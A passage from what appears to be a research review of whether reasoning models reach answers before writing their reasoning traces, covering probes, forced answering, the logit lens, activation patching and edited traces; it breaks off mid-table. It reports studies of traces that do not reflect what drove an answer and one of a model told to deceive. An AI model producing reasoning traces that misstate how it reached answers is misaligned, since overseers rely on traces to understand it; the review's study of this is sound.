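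The pooled score faded quickly too. Bulut suggests that the probe was picking up leftover information from the prompt, which weakens as the model writes. David attributed a similar decline to easy problems finishing early and leaving the sample. That can't explain this decline, because no attempts had dropped out by the 128th token. The replication may also differ from the original, since David found nearly constant accuracy within each difficulty group.

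A probe trained mainly on differences between problems could overlook differences between attempts. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. This probe scored 0.490 after four tokens and 0.556 after 32, then stayed between 0.52 and 0.54. A small signal about the attempt seems to appear once the model has written a sentence or two.

Bulut also trained a separate probe for each problem. After four tokens, three of the 22 problems had a strong signal, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92. In two of them, the failed attempts were typically four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model had apparently skipped most of its reasoning in those attempts, and the first few tokens already differed when it was about to do so. In the third problem, successes and failures were about equally long, so something else must have distinguished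 them.

These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On the problems the model failed most often, Bulut found no early sign of which attempts would succeed.

### A test planned in advance

The remaining test used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3. Bulut fixed the analysis before looking at the test data. The question-only baseline included each problem's rated difficulty, its topic, simple counts from its text and which model was attempting it. Bulut then added fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of each attempt, such as how uncertain the model was about the next token and how much its hidden states changed from one token to the next.

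The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test detected no gain but could easily have missed a moderate one. The test covered only 33 attempts at 17 problems. Removing the rated difficulty from the baseline raised its AUROC to 0.91, although that should have made prediction harder, which also suggests the results were noisy. The fifteen summary measurements also discard most of what a hidden state contains, and a probe on the full states might have found more.

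Bulut tested internal signals only in small, compressed models and only on mathematics. Bulut predicts, but does not test, that the same controls would also lower the scores Zhang and colleagues got by probing hidden states just after intermediate answers.

Research on agents extends the point to programming and to a much larger model. In 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, predictors that read the visible record of a run scored within 0.01 of chance when comparing attempts at the same task, from the second turn to the twentieth. In about 80,000 runs by Llama models, the score on same-task comparisons rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Some of that rise may reflect which runs lasted twenty turns, but it suggests that signs of failure can build up as an agent works.

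### Difficulty for whom

"Difficulty" can mean how hard a problem is for people, for language models in general or for one particular model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* compares difficulty for people with difficulty for a particular model, using problems from a school mathematics competition and students' results to measure human difficulty. The researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. They used rank correlation to measure how well the probes ordered the problems by difficulty. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

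| Target | Model | Probe | Word-based predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Model's success rate | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Human difficulty | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The probes beat a predictor based on the words in each problem, so the hidden states held more information about difficulty than the wording did. The probes also ranked problems by human difficulty better than by the model's success rate. Part of this gap may come from noise in the labels, because the researchers estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on each problem from only five attempts.

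Even so, probes trained on a model's results predicted its failures better than the problems' difficulty for people did. The researchers conclude that each model encodes how difficult problems are for that particular model. The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because a difficulty that language models share with each other but not with people would give the same result.

Hidden states don't always add much to what a question's category already predicts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with baselines that included the category, which separated questions with success rates of 62%, 33% and 20%. Reading the hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points, and made them slightly worse within one category. All these changes were within the noise. The paper points out that correctness depends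 on the world as well as on the model, so a model doesn't have to represent it at all.

### Why longer reasoning is harder to predict

GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how much it reasons. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that the linear probe became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer, even though the model solved more problems. In this test, the researchers took the most common of five answers as the model's answer. The last four columns give AUROCs.

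| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Words | Problem length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

If the first pass determined the outcome and the trace only described it, a longer trace should not make success harder to predict or help the model solve more problems. Someone who favours recognition could reply that the information is still there in a form a linear probe can't read, since the neural network reached 0.76 at high effort. But that result may be a fluke, because a similar network did much worse than the linear probe at ranking the competition problems by success rate at that setting, with a correlation of 0.11 against 0.40.

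Written reasoning easily explains the fall, because a model with more room to work can check a result or try another method, so more of what determines success happens after the prompt. Hidden reasoning explains it about as well, because each extra token also gives the network another forward pass. But neither account strictly predicts a fall. A longer solution has more places to go wrong, so its length could become a better predictor of failure.

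The last two columns matter most to the view that the probe mainly measures how hard a problem is. Predictors given only the problem's words or its length also got worse, by 0.10 and 0.16 respectively, compared with 0.14 for the linear probe. This suggests that extra reasoning let the model solve many of the problems that looked hard, and that fewer visible features distinguished the ones it still failed. Much of the probe's decline may therefore have little to do with hidden states.

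The numbers are also unreliable. The researchers describe them as averages over three collections, including the 2025 AIME competition. At high effort, the model solved 28 of that competition's 30 problems (93.3%), so its AUROC there depends on only two failures. The fall is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that the first pass fixes the outcome.

### Whether stated confidence is about the model itself

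The same question arises when researchers ask models directly whether they expect to succeed, as Cao and colleagues did. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether the replies reflect what a particular model can do or only how hard a question looks. They asked 20 models, yes or no, whether they would succeed on questions from six collections covering facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

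On the factual and legal questions, the models' replies reflected largely the same ranking of difficulty. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they answered no. On general-knowledge questions, a single shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence.

Moran and Whiting then looked at questions that one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't. If the replies reflect self-knowledge, the confident model should do better on those questions. They measured this with a correlation (from −1 to 1) and found averages of 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on Olympiad mathematics. Even these small effects disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy.

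One collection of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, because an average of 0.072 remained. This effect came from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. Those models often solved the problem while considering whether they could and then reported the result, which is a sensible way to answer but isn't a forecast made before the work.

The average reply of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own replies did. On general knowledge, Claude 3 Haiku's own replies over 20 trials predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.622, while the average reply of all the models reached 0.750. Metcalfe and Wiebe found a similar pattern in people, whose results on a problem were easier to predict from the whole group's success than from their own forecasts.

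These findings concern the confidence that models state, and a yes-or-no reply is a crude measure of it. A probe might still find information in a model about how its own attempt will go, even if the model doesn't report it. But the findings make stated confidence weaker evidence that a model has this information.

### Signs of how an attempt is going

Several other studies looked for differences between attempts, with mixed results. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a first-step AUROC of 0.787 without controlling for difficulty. It also compares attempts at the same problem, but using completed traces. In four models, failed traces had higher average error scores than successful ones, by between 0.13 and 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these differences correspond to a within-problem AUROC between 0.54 and 0.69. In a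 model trained to reason at length, successful traces had the higher average score, but only 14 problems had both outcomes and the difference was not statistically significant.

A probe that could tell good attempts from bad ones should also be able to pick a good one. When the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write twelve solutions to each problem, at least one was right for 91% of problems. The probe's choice was right 70% of the time, a random choice 72%, and the most common answer 75%. With a smaller model, the probe beat random choice by about six points, but the most common answer still did much better.

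Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, tried the same thing much earlier. A diffusion language model starts with blank positions and fills them in over many steps, rather than writing left to right. They started five attempts at each of a set of data-formatting tasks, scored the attempts after one step, and continued only the most promising. This produced no improvement, so they conclude that the early signal reflects the difficulty of the task. On mathematics, science and programming tasks, the probe's AUROC rose by 0.08 to 0.11 as the models filled in their answers. Some of that increase could come from information about the attempt, but by the end the probe can also use features of a finished answer.

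*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer signal, using ten answers to each question. Its probe ranked correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question well above chance, though on every dataset it scored lower on this than it did overall. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well. This suggests that hidden states can distinguish between attempts at the same question, but it isn't evidence that they do so early.

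#### A signal from the first 48 tokens

The best evidence for an early signal about the attempt comes from Kirin's logic questions, in which Ouro-RLTT used a few facts and rules to classify a statement as true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of attempts in which the model had not yet given an answer. Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and repeated the test on GSM8K and on another version of the model.

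| Test | Pairs | Correct attempt scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, questions kept out of training | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic, all suitable pairs | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Logic, another version of the model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

Difficulty can't explain the results in the first two rows, because each pair compares two attempts at the same question. The results in the last two rows are inconclusive, since both intervals include 50%.

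The probe seems mostly to have detected that the model was about to answer hastily. In 78% of the 237 logic pairs, the incorrect attempt reached its final answer sooner than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others. Similarly, Bulut found that failed attempts at two problems were much shorter than successful ones.

The signal was in the visible text as well as the hidden states. A simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. The attempts had therefore already begun to differ in their wording, and those differences helped predict the outcome.

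An early sign that the model will answer quickly does not show that it has already found its answer. On the same question, the model tended to be right when it took longer. The extra reasoning may have helped, though something else could explain both the slower answers and the correct ones.

### When a trace becomes unrecoverable

Grading only the final answer does not show when an attempt failed. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied when failures occur in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They cut incorrect reasoning traces at many points and had the model continue several times from each. The share of continuations that reached the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point.

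Let *V*ₜ be that chance after step *t*. It can dip and recover, for example if the model makes a mistake and later corrects it. They therefore used the highest chance at that step or any later one:

*V*ₜ* = max(*V*ₜ, *V*ₜ₊₁, …)

A trace counted as unrecoverable from the first step at which *V*ₜ was 0.1 or less. By this measure, some problems were out of the model's reach before it wrote anything. Other traces became unrecoverable at a later step, such as one that introduced a sign error the model never corrected. The rest were near misses, which remained recoverable throughout but ended in a wrong answer.

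More than half of the incorrect traces belonged to problems that were out of reach from the start. For these, predicting failure means recognising that the problem is too hard. Traces that became unrecoverable partway through typically did so about 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Their chance of success was usually fairly low by then, so many had probably been deteriorating for a while, but their outcomes were not fixed when the model finished reading the prompt.

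Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict final correctness and read its score at the end of each trace. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using text features. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe assigned at least a 50% chance of success to 81% of the traces that had become unrecoverable partway through. The rate of this error was about the same on problems that were out of reach, but only 47% on near misses.

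The probe gave its lowest scores to near misses. If it had measured difficulty alone, its lowest scores should have gone to the problems that were out of reach. This suggests that, by the end of a trace, the probe was also picking up something about the attempt. However, a second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, tended to score near misses higher than traces that had become unrecoverable, so the signal a probe appears to find depends partly on how researchers train it.

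They also tried to locate the step at which a trace became unrecoverable. Their baseline was a rule that always pointed to the same fraction of the way through the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did no better than this rule in any of the ten runs. The one type of probe they tested in the larger model did worse than the rule every time.

The hidden states may still contain the information, since an average of several probes beat the rule under one of two training schemes. Subhnil and colleagues suspect that their labels were too noisy, because they estimated each chance of success from 4 to 16 continuations. For about half the traces, they also read the final step's hidden state from an earlier point than they intended.

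### Whether the model uses its estimate of difficulty

Even if hidden states contain a good estimate of difficulty, the model may not use it. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, tested this for reasoning length. They trained linear probes to predict how much Qwen3.5-4B would write on each of 497 competition problems, using length as a measure of difficulty. On problems left out of training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79 with the actual lengths. Probes on four different models ranked the problems in nearly the same order, which again suggests that different models find the same problems difficult.

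They then steered Qwen by pushing the prompt's hidden states at one middle layer two standard deviations along the probe's direction, toward either harder or easier problems. If the model used this direction to decide how long to reason, its traces should have become longer or shorter. The lengths predicted by probes on later layers shifted by about 20%, assuming natural logarithms, but the actual length of the model's reasoning did not change.

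So a property can be easy to read from hidden states without controlling the behaviour it predicts. This makes early prediction weaker evidence of an early decision, since the model may never use the information that predicts its success. The result covers only one direction, at one layer and one strength, in one model. Ishraq and colleagues found that difficulty was spread over roughly 20 to 50 directions, so shifting the hidden states along many of them at once might have changed the behaviour. They also note that other researchers found a direction for reasoning length that, unlike theirs, did change how long a model reasoned.

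## Whether the answer itself is present early

An early answer is harder to dismiss than an early prediction of success, because the difficulty of a problem can predict whether a model will succeed but not what the answer is. If researchers give a model 17 × 24 and can extract 408 before it writes any working, then the 340 and 68 it later writes did not produce that answer. The model may have recalled 408 or multiplied the numbers in its hidden states.

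On hard mathematics problems, the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong, was mostly missing early on. When Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama 30% of the way through its Olympiad solutions, only 21 of 100 answers matched the final ones. Results for other kinds of question are very different.

### Large models on multiple-choice questions

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. At successive points in each trace, they compared predictions of the model's final answer from a probe, from forced answering, and from a separate model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini read the text so far and named the option it pointed to, or replied "N/A" if the text did not yet point to one.

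Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, probably because no one token reliably holds the answer in a long trace. Boppana and colleagues instead used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token and predicts one of four options from the weighted average of the hidden states. They trained it on MMLU-Redux, a broad set of questions that mostly test factual recall, and also applied it to GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions.

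On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, well before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predictions began near chance and improved as the trace went on.

To measure this contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply Gemini's and the probe's accuracies rose. If Gemini's accuracy rises while the probe's stays high and flat, the text is only revealing information that the hidden states already held. If both rise at the same rate, the difference between the slopes is close to zero.

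| Model and questions | Slope gap, probe and Gemini | Slope gap, forced answers and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 seems to have arrived at its answers to the science questions as it wrote. For GPT-OSS, the gap on those questions was still about half as large as on MMLU-Redux, so the difference between easy and hard questions is much less clear.

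Multiple-choice questions also make an early match easy. Random guessing matches the final answer a quarter of the time, and a model that can rule out two options will match it about half the time without solving the question. The probe always had to pick an option, but Gemini could decline, so Gemini's score reflects what was already in the text rather than guesses.

#### Settled and unsettled traces

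One MMLU-Redux question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to one option before R1 wrote anything, and its confidence did not change. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

Another question was about what a line of Python 3 code would print. The probe's confidence in the answer that fits Python 2 rose to 90%. At the 38th step, R1 started writing about how Python 3 differs, and both the trace and the probe switched to another option. Later text can therefore change the answer even after the probe's confidence in one option is high.

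Gemini also marked the places where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In the 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces where the probe stayed at 90% confidence or above throughout, there were 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. They are therefore about twice as common in traces where the internal answer is less settled, but that difference is too small to support the paper's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction.

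The timing is also unclear. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in other ten-step windows. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before the shifts. Changing the window length changed the results considerably.

#### Larger models settle earlier

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained on R1's output. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance, while the probe for R1 itself was accurate almost immediately. Results for the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar, so most of the trend comes from the smallest model and R1. R1 probably stores more of the facts needed to answer these questions.

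Finally, they stopped R1 once the probe was confident enough and used the probe's answer instead of R1's. On MMLU-Redux, a confidence threshold of 95% kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of its tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, the later part of the trace often didn't change the answer.

### How often the answer changes

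Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, compared multiple-choice questions with other tasks. They forced a model to answer before its trace and again after every sentence of it. In two of the tasks, the answer was an action, either choosing a tool from a list or writing a search query. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B and counts every change of answer, however brief. The last column covers only traces in which the answer changed.

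| Task | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Share of trace after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 0.21 | 41% |
| Four-option questions | 58.6% | 3.59 | 36% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 0.85 | 65% |
| Numeric problems | 19.4% | 7.15 | 43% |

The paper's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B's answers changed on only 32% of queries. This average excludes brief flips and includes tool choices, which almost never changed. Without tool choices, it would be about 43%. On numeric problems, about three in four answers changed, even excluding brief flips.

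Numeric answers also depended far more on the trace. Skipping it cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the four-option questions and by 60 points on the numeric problems. So on most of the numeric problems that Qwen3-4B could solve, it could not give the correct answer when forced to answer at the start. These problems were also easier to guess than most numeric problems, because Datta and colleagues kept only those whose correct answer is a single token.

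The model could often have stopped early once it had done enough work. Stopping when a trained probe detected that the answer had settled cut 41% of the tokens on numeric problems and lowered accuracy by less than three points. Cutting 58% of the tokens lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

On problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, only 16% of the trace came after the last change of answer. This share rises to 33% if researchers ignore changes that last only a few sentences, so the estimate of how early a model settles depends heavily on which changes they count. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), which cut traces short in 11 languages, also found early answers less often on harder problems.

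### Arithmetic, one equation at a time

Forced answering shows only the final answer. To see when a model has each intermediate result, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models small algebra problems such as this one:

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to set out their working. In the expected trace, a model first copied out both equations and gave the result "B = 5". It then returned to the equation for A, substituted 5 to get "A = 1 + 5", and ended with "A = 6".

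Calculating B takes one addition, and calculating A takes two. Kudo and colleagues trained separate linear probes for every layer and token position to decode the value of each letter. If the model computed the answer while reading the question, the probes should decode 5 for B and 6 for A before the trace begins.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the trace predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%. In five of the nine models, the score for A was exactly 17.8%, which is probably the score for always predicting the most common digit. Probes could reliably read B only when Qwen was about to write the 5, and A only when it was about to write the 6.

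A longer problem shows the same pattern. If C = 1 + 2, B = 2 + C and A = 1 + B, the model has to find 3, then 5, then 6. The top row of the table comes from a simpler problem in which the question states the value outright.

| Additions needed | Readable before the trace | Readable during the trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One (C) | 50.6% | 100% |
| Two (B) | 22.6% | 100% |
| Three (A) | 18.1% | 100% |

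*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reached a different conclusion about single additions. Its probes could read the results of these additions before the trace with 99.7% accuracy, which suggested that the model did easy sums while reading and harder ones while writing. But the same sums could appear in the probes' training and test data. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits give a single-digit result, so with 10,000 training examples a probe could learn that "2 + 3" goes with 5 even if the model had not added the numbers. When the 2026 version used different sums for training and testing, the accuracy fell to about 50%.

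That score is still well above guessing, so the model may do some of these sums early. The new test could also miss some, because a probe may not detect a 5 that the model computed from a sum missing from the probe's training data. The result is clearer for two or more additions, where predictions made before the trace were little better than guesses.

#### Swapping hidden states

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which hidden states the answer depended on. In this method, researchers run a model on two problems, such as one with B = 1 + 3 and another with B = 2 + 4, and copy some hidden states from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the first problem's result for the second problem, the copied states influence the result.

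Copying states from the question had little effect on Qwen's final answer, while copying states from the trace often changed it. When the model wrote the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", it relied on the states at "B = 5", not those at "B = 2 + 3". This suggests it reused the result it had written instead of adding again.

During these tests, the researchers kept the text of the trace fixed, so the written steps were always available to the model. The results show that the model used those steps, but don't establish that it needed them. In a separate test, the examples in the prompt went straight from question to answer. Qwen got 77.8% of the two-addition problems right without writing any steps, so it could often do both additions internally.

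The hidden states also differed in that test. Before the model answered, the probes could read A from them with 40.8% accuracy, compared with 17.9% when the examples showed full working. How much a model computes early may therefore depend on whether it is about to write its steps. If so, forced answering could underestimate what a model can do internally, because it interrupts a model that was going to write them out.

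Kudo and colleagues contrast their results with those of Cox, whose answer probes worked well on questions about sport but poorly on a logical deduction task. The answer seems to appear early when the model can recall it or reach it by association, and later when finding it takes several steps that build on each other.

### Forecasts from news articles

Forecasting questions aren't multiple choice, so a model can't match its later answer by picking one of four letters. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to answer questions about future events using news articles in the prompt. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section to make it answer at once, and compared that answer with the one it gave after reasoning freely.

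The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two collections from Al Jazeera's news coverage. Some of the mismatches are probably ordinary variation, because a smaller model from the same family often gave different reasoned answers to the same question. At best, 66% of its reasoned answers agreed with the most common one.

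The model's stated confidence hardly depended on the reasoning either. Across test questions, its confidence with and without a reasoning trace had a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. It usually made the model favour its leading answer more strongly, even when that answer was wrong. Of the questions the model got wrong at first, reasoning corrected 4%, and the model still favoured the same wrong answer on 72%.

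Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether its forecast would be correct. At the end of the prompt, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76. They did not have to identify the answer, so this is a prediction of success like those in earlier studies.

The articles account for much of this. The smaller model was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when they did not. If most of the task is to pick a likely candidate out of the articles, the model may have little left to compute in its trace. The results therefore show early answers beyond multiple choice, but not on problems that need a chain of calculations.

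The traces also did not always reflect what had influenced a forecast. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. In 460 cases, this moved the model's stated probability by more than five points. In 107 of those cases, the wording of the trace changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt. Each probability was an average of only three attempts, so some of the shifts may be noise.

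### When an answer counts as settled

These studies all need a rule for when a model has committed to an answer, and different rules can give different results for the same trace. Suppose the correct option is C and the forced answers at five points in a trace are B, C, B, C and C. If commitment is the point after which the forced answer no longer changes, it comes at the fourth point. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) places it at the first point where the forced answer is correct, which here is the second.

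Their rule can count a lucky guess as a commitment. A model that picked one of four options at random at each of five points would choose the correct one at least once 76% of the time. The rule also leaves out any trace that never yields the correct answer, although a model can commit to a wrong answer just as firmly.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a definition that needs neither a probe nor an interruption. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied repeated attempts.) On a yes-or-no question, they take the probability that the model would continue with a "yes" answer and the probability that it would continue with a "no", and calculate

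δ = log Pr(yes) − log Pr(no).

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.03, δ, the natural log of their ratio, is about 2.3, and "yes" has 91% of their combined probability. The model counts as committed from the earliest point where its eventual answer leads by a δ of at least 2 in either direction (about 88% of the combined probability) and the preferred answer does not change afterwards. Because the rule uses the eventual answer, researchers can apply it only after the model has answered. The result also depends on which wordings of "yes" and "no" they score.

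Qwen3-4B had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even, and whether one sum was larger than another, writing several lines before each verdict. On the standard parity questions, it stated its verdict after about 43 tokens and had committed to it about 17 tokens earlier, more than halfway through. On the comparisons, it stated its verdict after about 37 tokens and had committed to it about 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. A rough estimate may be enough to compare two sums, but parity depends on every number.

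The model got every parity question right but only 84% of the comparisons. In eight of the comparisons it got wrong, it had committed to the wrong answer well before stating it. So the measure tracks the answer a model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. According to the paper, an early preference does not show that the remaining text has no effect. When the researchers steered the hidden states, δ shifted slightly, but the final answers did not reliably change.

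#### Three senses of faithfulness

Parekh and Goyal distinguish three senses in which a trace can be "faithful". A trace is temporally faithful if the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable. It is logically faithful if the written premises entail the answer. It is causally faithful if the visible steps caused the model's internal computation.

A trace can meet one of these standards and fail another. A valid proof followed by a long restatement is logically faithful but not temporally faithful. The reverse is true of a short, invalid argument that ends as soon as the model has its answer. Early-answer tests measure temporal faithfulness. They bear on causation only for the steps after the answer, and even those steps may be a check that could have changed the model's answer.

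### Reading answers from the layers

The logit lens is another way to look for an answer without interrupting the model. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if each were the last.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the lens on nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied by task, from 4.4% for one model on planning problems to 91.6% for another on broad-knowledge questions.

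Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into overlapping types and put 58% of them in a category they call "confabulated steps", in which the lens reading barely changes while the trace continues. They take this as evidence that the model's answer was already fixed. In 314 traces with such steps, the answer never changed during these steps, and replacing their text had almost no effect on accuracy.

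But a step would also count as a mismatch with little change if the answer had appeared in the text while the lens kept giving it a low probability. This could easily happen when a trace goes through all the options, including the correct one. The lens is also best at detecting what the model is about to write, so it may miss an answer that the hidden states hold in another form. So the 58% is not a reliable estimate of how often models settle on an answer before they write it.

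### What an early answer leaves open

If a model can already give its eventual answer before the trace begins, it didn't need the trace to reach that answer. So on that problem, the model didn't get its answer by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. The trace could still have changed the answer, as the Python question shows.

A model may have an answer early because it recognized the question or because it reasoned without writing out the steps. R1 probably just remembered what "New World Order" meant, while Greenblatt's models had to retrieve two numbers and add them, also without writing anything. Both would answer immediately if forced to, so we can't use the timing of the answer to distinguish recognition from hidden reasoning.

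Kudo and colleagues' problems come closer to separating the two. When Qwen answered them without written steps, the probes could read B before the answer with 69.1% accuracy, and A with 40.8%. We would expect this if the model computed B on the way to A, whereas a model that simply recognised the whole problem would not need to compute B. But in another test, probes could partly read the value of a letter that was irrelevant to the answer, so the presence of B does not prove that the model used it. Testing this would require changing the model's internal value of B without changing the question, and checking whether A changes too.

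## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers can edit the trace to test whether the answer depends on the written steps, or edit the hidden states to test whether it depends on what a probe has found there.

### Readable but unused

A probe trained to detect a property in a model's hidden states may instead detect something correlated with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, gives parts of speech as an example. Some parts of speech contain more common words than others, so a probe trained to recognise them may be detecting how common a word is. Even if a probe has found the right property, later layers may not use it.

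A model can also use information that probes can barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the hidden states for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from those states. In the final layer, probes could recover the count, but swapping the states did not affect the answer.

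In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information a probe can read from a model's hidden states also affects its output. The model, Gemma-2-9B, had to label factual statements true or false while under instructions to deceive. The researchers broke its hidden states down into thousands of components, called features. They ranked the features by how closely they lined up with a truth probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

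### Cutting and corrupting the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of cutting traces short and putting mistakes into them. The researchers used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer from each partial trace. In another, a second model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued the trace from there before answering.

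One question says that 30% of Huhulians own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, then asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model correctly calculated 7.2%. When its trace said 20% instead of 24%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer. The answer followed the mistake in the trace, although the question still contained the correct figure.

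The last two columns below show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers made the cut or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
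| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

With no trace, the model gave a different answer on more than 60% of the AQuA questions, but on fewer than 10% of the questions in three of the science sets. The trace made little difference on the science questions because the model could already answer most of them without it.

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the model's answer but barely improved its accuracy, so it must have made almost as many correct answers wrong as it corrected. A small gain in accuracy is therefore not good evidence that the trace has little effect on a model's answers.

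Lanham and colleagues also replaced the traces with rows of dots. This gave the model extra forward passes but no written steps, and its accuracy did not improve. Wang cites experiments in which filler preserved much of the benefit, so the result may depend on the model and the task. Rewording the traces made little difference, which suggests that the model was using their content rather than information hidden in their exact wording.

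On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on their traces. This could be because they can do more of the work internally or because they have memorised more answers. The study predates models trained to reason at length, so its percentages may not apply to them.

### Removing a trace or replacing it

Cox and colleagues tested five models trained to follow instructions, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima), judge whether behaviour was acceptable, judge whether a statement about sport was plausible, and deduce the order of objects.

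For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. They either replaced the model's trace with an ellipsis or had GPT-5 edit the trace to imply the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Average accuracy gain from a trace | AUROC of answer probe before the trace | Changed with no trace | Changed with a wrong trace |
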